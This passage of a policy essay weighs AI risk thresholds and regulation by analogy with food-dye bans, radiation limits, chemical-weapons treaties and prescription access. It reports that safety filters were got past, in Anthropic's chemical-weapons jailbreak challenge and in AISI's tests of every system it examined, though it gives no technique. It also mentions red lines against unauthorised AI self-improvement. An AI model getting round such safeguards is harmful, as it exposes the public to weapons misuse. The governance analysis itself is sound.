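Many critics think the present thresholds are too vague to hold anyone to. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard can't fully explain the low scores. The scores predate the 2026 revisions, and they measure companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do.

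Others worry that the thresholds are too permissive or that companies haven't settled what to do when a model crosses them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, described the framework as not much of a commitment and raised particular concerns about the cyber thresholds. It also criticized OpenAI for not yet having worked out how to respond to a Critical model. Sixteen months later, OpenAI suspected that it had such a model and was still strengthening its controls.

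The same episode also supports the defenders of thresholds. Because the framework had a Critical level, OpenAI had to ask whether Astra had reached it, say so in public and delay parts of the work. Some of the delay followed from the attack on Hugging Face in July, so the threshold doesn't account for all of it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, goes further. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run of a certain type, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

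Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, defend thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* while accepting many of the criticisms. They acknowledge that estimates for rare disasters may give a very wide range instead of a single threshold, and that capability is an imperfect guide to risk. But they would rather set "good, not perfect" thresholds now, with generous safety margins, than wait until a disaster has produced better data. This seems right to me, provided that people remember the margins, because without them an imperfect threshold is as likely to be too high as too low.

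RAND has applied the idea to specialised biological software. In a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, participants strongly supported "if-then" rules that tie a specific trigger to a response decided in advance. RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (8 December 2026) proposes rules of this kind, which link particular hazardous capabilities to policy responses. It also includes steps that governments can take before the capabilities arrive.

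RAND argues that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that present arrangements can't respond in anything close to real time. Its approach addresses the complaint that OpenAI has no plan for Critical models, because the rule itself specifies the response. But someone still has to notice when the rule's condition has been met. That may be difficult for biological software that anyone can download and modify, since the first person to cross the threshold may be a graduate student with no reason to test for it.

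## Rules for substances and capabilities without a safe level

RAND's if-then rules take effect when a model crosses a threshold, so they are little help if nobody knows where a safe threshold would be. Lawmakers have had the same difficulty with cancer-causing dyes, radiation, germs and nerve agents. They have responded in four ways, each of which has a counterpart in AI: banning the hazard outright, requiring people to keep reducing exposure, allowing it only for certain purposes and in certain amounts, and restricting it to trusted people.

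### A ban that ignores the dose

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a dye in sweets, cakes and some medicines, because high doses cause thyroid tumours in male rats. But the FDA (2025) said that the way the dye causes cancer in rats does not occur in humans, and that claims of a risk to people "are not supported by the available scientific information".

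The formal order, FDA's *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), gives 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day as the agency's highest estimate of what people consume. In rats, a daily dose of 35.8 milligrams per kilogram had no observed effect on the thyroid hormones involved. The order calls this a 210-fold margin, although the two doses are only about 143 times apart. Both figures exceed the usual hundredfold margin, and the FDA concluded that the dye met its general safety standard.

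The FDA withdrew the dye anyway because the Delaney Clause required it to. Congress adopted this rule for food additives in 1958 and for colourings in 1960. It forbids the FDA to approve an additive that causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of dose or use. According to The Daily Intake's *FDA Denies Request for Public Hearing on Repeal of Authorizations*, the FDA refused to make an exception for a company that used the dye to check that medicine was evenly mixed into animal feed.

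The rule made more sense in 1960. The health secretary, Arthur Flemming, told Congress that "no one can tell us with any assurance" how to find a safe dose of a carcinogen. Congressman Delaney thought colourings had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". There is little reason to accept any dose of a substance that may be harmful at every dose and has only a trivial benefit.

Both remarks appear in a 1987 appeal court ruling on two cosmetic dyes. Government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in nine million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young*, Judge Williams (1987) agreed that these risks were trivial but held, "with some reluctance", that the clause has no exception for trivial risks. He also pointed out that the ban could make people less safe. A manufacturer that can't use a dye with a one-in-20-million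 risk of cancer may switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other harm, which the law allows.

The 1960 argument applies well to specific help with biological weapons, since banning that help would lose no benefit, but poorly to general models, which are far more valuable than lipstick colors. Judge Williams's point about substitutes also applies, because people who lose access to a closed model may switch to an open-weight one with no safeguards.

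### Zero depends on the instrument

The standard objection to a zero limit is that nobody can measure zero. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, recalls that until the mid-1950s chemists usually reported anything below 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide as none. An FDA scientist later estimated that detection of chemicals in food had improved a millionfold. A food could therefore become illegal even though its contents hadn't changed. Meadows recounts that the growth hormone diethylstilbestrol was legal in animal feed while people assumed that none reached the meat, and that officials banned it when better tests found some.

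Tests of AI models have a detection limit too, because they can miss an ability that the model would show with more tokens or better tools. Under a strict ban, a model could become illegal after a year on the market because a better test found a banned ability.

The objection is strong for traces and impurities but weak for Red No. 3, because a baker who puts a dye in a cake knows it is there. Defenders of flat bans can say that an inspector only has to check whether the recipe includes the dye, without estimating how much cake people eat. Some possible AI rules would be similarly easy to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights, but it takes months of disputed testing to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

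Defenders also say that a flat ban is harder to erode, and the 1987 case supports them. The FDA had tried to create an exception for risks below one in a million, and the judges told it to ask Congress. But officials can weaken a ban without creating a formal exception. Merrill, a former chief counsel of the FDA, found only four times when the agency had relied on the clause to keep a substance out of food. It allowed one green dye that contained traces of a carcinogen by applying the clause to the dye as a whole and not to its impurities. By 1990 the FDA had also accepted that Red No. 3 causes cancer in rats. It ended the dye's use in cosmetics that year but allowed it in food for decades, until campaigners petitioned.

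Congress has also made exceptions. The 1996 pesticide law replaced the ban on cancer-causing residues in processed food with a one-in-a-million limit on cancer risk (Turner, 2011). Congress had to make this change openly, by passing a law, and an absolute rule can probably guarantee no more than that.

### Red lines for AI

The closest AI counterpart to the Delaney Clause is a campaign for international "red lines". The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines these as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". It asks governments to agree on them by the end of 2026, with national regulators and an international inspectorate to enforce them. More than 200 prominent people, including 10 Nobel laureates, had signed the call when it began in September 2025, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025).

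The campaign doesn't endorse particular lines, but its examples show how hard it is to write a rule that doesn't depend on dose. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons does set the limit at zero. Another example would forbid the uncontrolled release of cyber-attack agents that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them, so the line would move whenever defenders got faster. A third would forbid developing systems that can "significantly" improve themselves without human authorisation, and somebody would have to decide what is significant. Lines like the last two are capability thresholds, and a regulator would have the same trouble deciding when a model had crossed one.

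With less than a month left, governments are far from meeting the deadline. In late November the UN secretary-general was still asking for a global framework on AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). A UN committee passed a milder draft, about the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, by only 79 votes to 57 (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, ended that month with an agreement to hold more talks (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

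### As low as reasonably achievable

Regulators cannot ban radiation from hospitals or nuclear power stations, so they have combined a maximum dose with a duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" below it. In July, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping this duty. The duty suits a harm with no known threshold because it treats every dose as worth reducing if the reduction is cheap enough.

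The word "reasonably" allows operators to take costs into account. American nuclear regulators have valued sparing a person one millisievert at about $520. Suppose a $100,000 shield would spare a power station's workers 500 millisieverts in total. That is worth $260,000, so the operator should build it. A second shield at the same price might spare them only another 100 millisieverts, worth $52,000, so the operator could reasonably stop at one. British law is stricter. Since a 1949 case about a coal miner's death, employers have had to reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the operator would have to build the second shield too.

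Under this rule, AI developers would keep narrowing access to dangerous abilities, even in models below every capability threshold. A company that uses a model to answer questions about gas bills does not need it to find flaws in software, so switching off that ability would cost almost nothing. Later restrictions would cost more. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. On that estimate, each percentage point of exposure that a developer removes is worth about $680 million a year, and a check that turned away honest customers would be reasonable if it cost less than that per point. But with their lowest and highest figures for the cost of cybercrime, the value of a point ranges from $136 million to $1.4 billion, which could justify quite different decisions.

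A more basic problem with the radiation comparison is that workers get nothing from the radiation they absorb, so a shield reduces their dose without reducing the supply of electricity. With AI, access to the model is itself the benefit, so a restriction that stops attackers also takes something from everyone else unless the filter is very precise. The developer would also judge which restrictions are reasonable, even though each one would reduce its revenue and most of the harm from misuse would fall on strangers.

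For biological weapons the calculation hardly works at all, because no trial can measure how much a new safeguard reduces such a small probability.

### Types and quantities

The Biological Weapons Convention limits germs and toxins by "types" and "quantities" but sets no numerical limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more precise. It puts the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin, VX and ricin, on a list called Schedule 1 and allows them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, such as testing gas masks.

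A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. An approved research, medical or pharmaceutical facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for those purposes need not declare it. Even 100 grams of VX is about 10,000 lethal doses, since around 10 milligrams on the skin can kill an adult. The allowances are acceptable rather than harmless, large enough for research but far too small for a war. Inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

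Quantity is harder to define for an AI model, because people can copy the weights in minutes and every copy is as potent as the original. Germs, unlike chemicals, can also multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour could in principle become a billion in 15 hours. A fixed limit in grams would therefore mean much less for anthrax than for sarin, and a limit on the number of copies would mean little for a model.

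But producing germs in bulk requires fermenters, just as running models requires chips. However many copies of a model's weights a thief has, the number of agents he can run depends on his servers. If one server can run ten agents, he needs 1,000 servers to run 10,000. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits equipment by barring any reaction vessel larger than 100 litres from a country's main Schedule 1 facility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty similarly limits chips.

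Such a limit would restrain large-scale fraud, which needs many agents. It would do much less about biological weapons, because a skilled attacker may lack only one good answer, and that answer can also be copied.

Rules based on purpose are no easier to apply. A model trained only to design nerve agents has no peaceful justification, but a general model has thousands of legitimate uses. Someone also has to check the stated purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran its bioweapons program, Biopreparat, for years after joining.

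### Access by prescription

OpenAI and Anthropic already limit some of their models' strongest abilities to vetted users, much as a pharmacist dispenses fentanyl only to patients with a prescription. The companies can also watch how a customer uses a model and close the account, whereas a pharmacist can't see what happens to the tablets afterwards.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic extended this approach to all its new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused their general release so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on choices like these and is not a fixed probability. The pause lasts until Anthropic's misuse filters improve, and it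 does not withdraw Fable 5.2. Because it covers only general release, Anthropic could still supply new models to vetted customers.

Anthropic also announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. Amodei said the company may wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). No regulator required the pause or the delay, and Anthropic can end either at any time.

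The evidence on filters is mixed, and much of the public evidence is old. In February 2025 Anthropic invited people to get past a new filter and make its model answer eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 conversations with the model, four succeeded on all eight. That rate is low, but even one success can let others past the filter if the person shares the method. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also found that this was getting harder, taking about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Anthropic's decision to pause suggests that it does not consider its current filters good enough for stronger models.

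There is even less evidence on vetting, and neither company appears to have published how many malicious applicants it admits. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. A check that rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones would admit five malicious people and turn away 4,995 honest ones. Five more cybercriminals would hardly change the total amount of cybercrime, but five people trying to make a biological weapon might be far too many.

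Vetting also misses people who get access through someone else. People who misuse prescription painkillers often get them from a friend or relative, and the illegal resellers that the NCSC described similarly sell accounts to others.

### After one failure

The four kinds of rule differ in what they cost and in what anyone can do once they have failed.

| Rule for AI | Benefits lost | What outsiders would have to check | After one failure |
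|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Everything the banned ability or use could have done | Whether anyone has built or used it | Others know that it can be done |
| Continuous reduction | Whatever honest users lose with each restriction | Whether the developer's cost estimates are honest | The developer tightens access |
| Purpose and quantity | Little, for users with a good reason and enough chips | Stated purposes and the number of chips | Inspectors can seize chips but may miss copies |
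| Vetted access | Help for honest people who are refused or never apply | Vetting records and logs of use | The developer closes the account but can't take back what the user learned |

Of these rules, a ban is the easiest to check when it covers a visible act. Banning a general ability gives up the most benefit. The other rules preserve more of the benefit, but they need a developer or an inspector who keeps some control over the model.

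Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer tighten access, ask new users what they want the model for or close anyone's account. If a company discovers a dangerous ability six months after releasing a closed model, it can withdraw the model that day. With an open-weight model, the danger lasts until there are adequate defences against that ability. If that takes five years, people are exposed to the danger for about ten times as long as with the closed model.

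Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can study a model that no company can take away from them. A developer could keep some of these benefits by first offering a model through its own service for six months, then publishing the weights only if nothing alarming turned up. The trial would not reveal dangers that appear only when people retrain the model, and it would achieve little if a competitor had already published an equally good model.

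Safeguards that reduce a model's potency are the most likely to keep working after the model is published. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested one in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data of a fairly small model. The model still lacked this knowledge after they retrained it on 300 million tokens of such text, and its general abilities did not noticeably suffer. But it could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so the method would do little to stop an attacker who already had the right documents.
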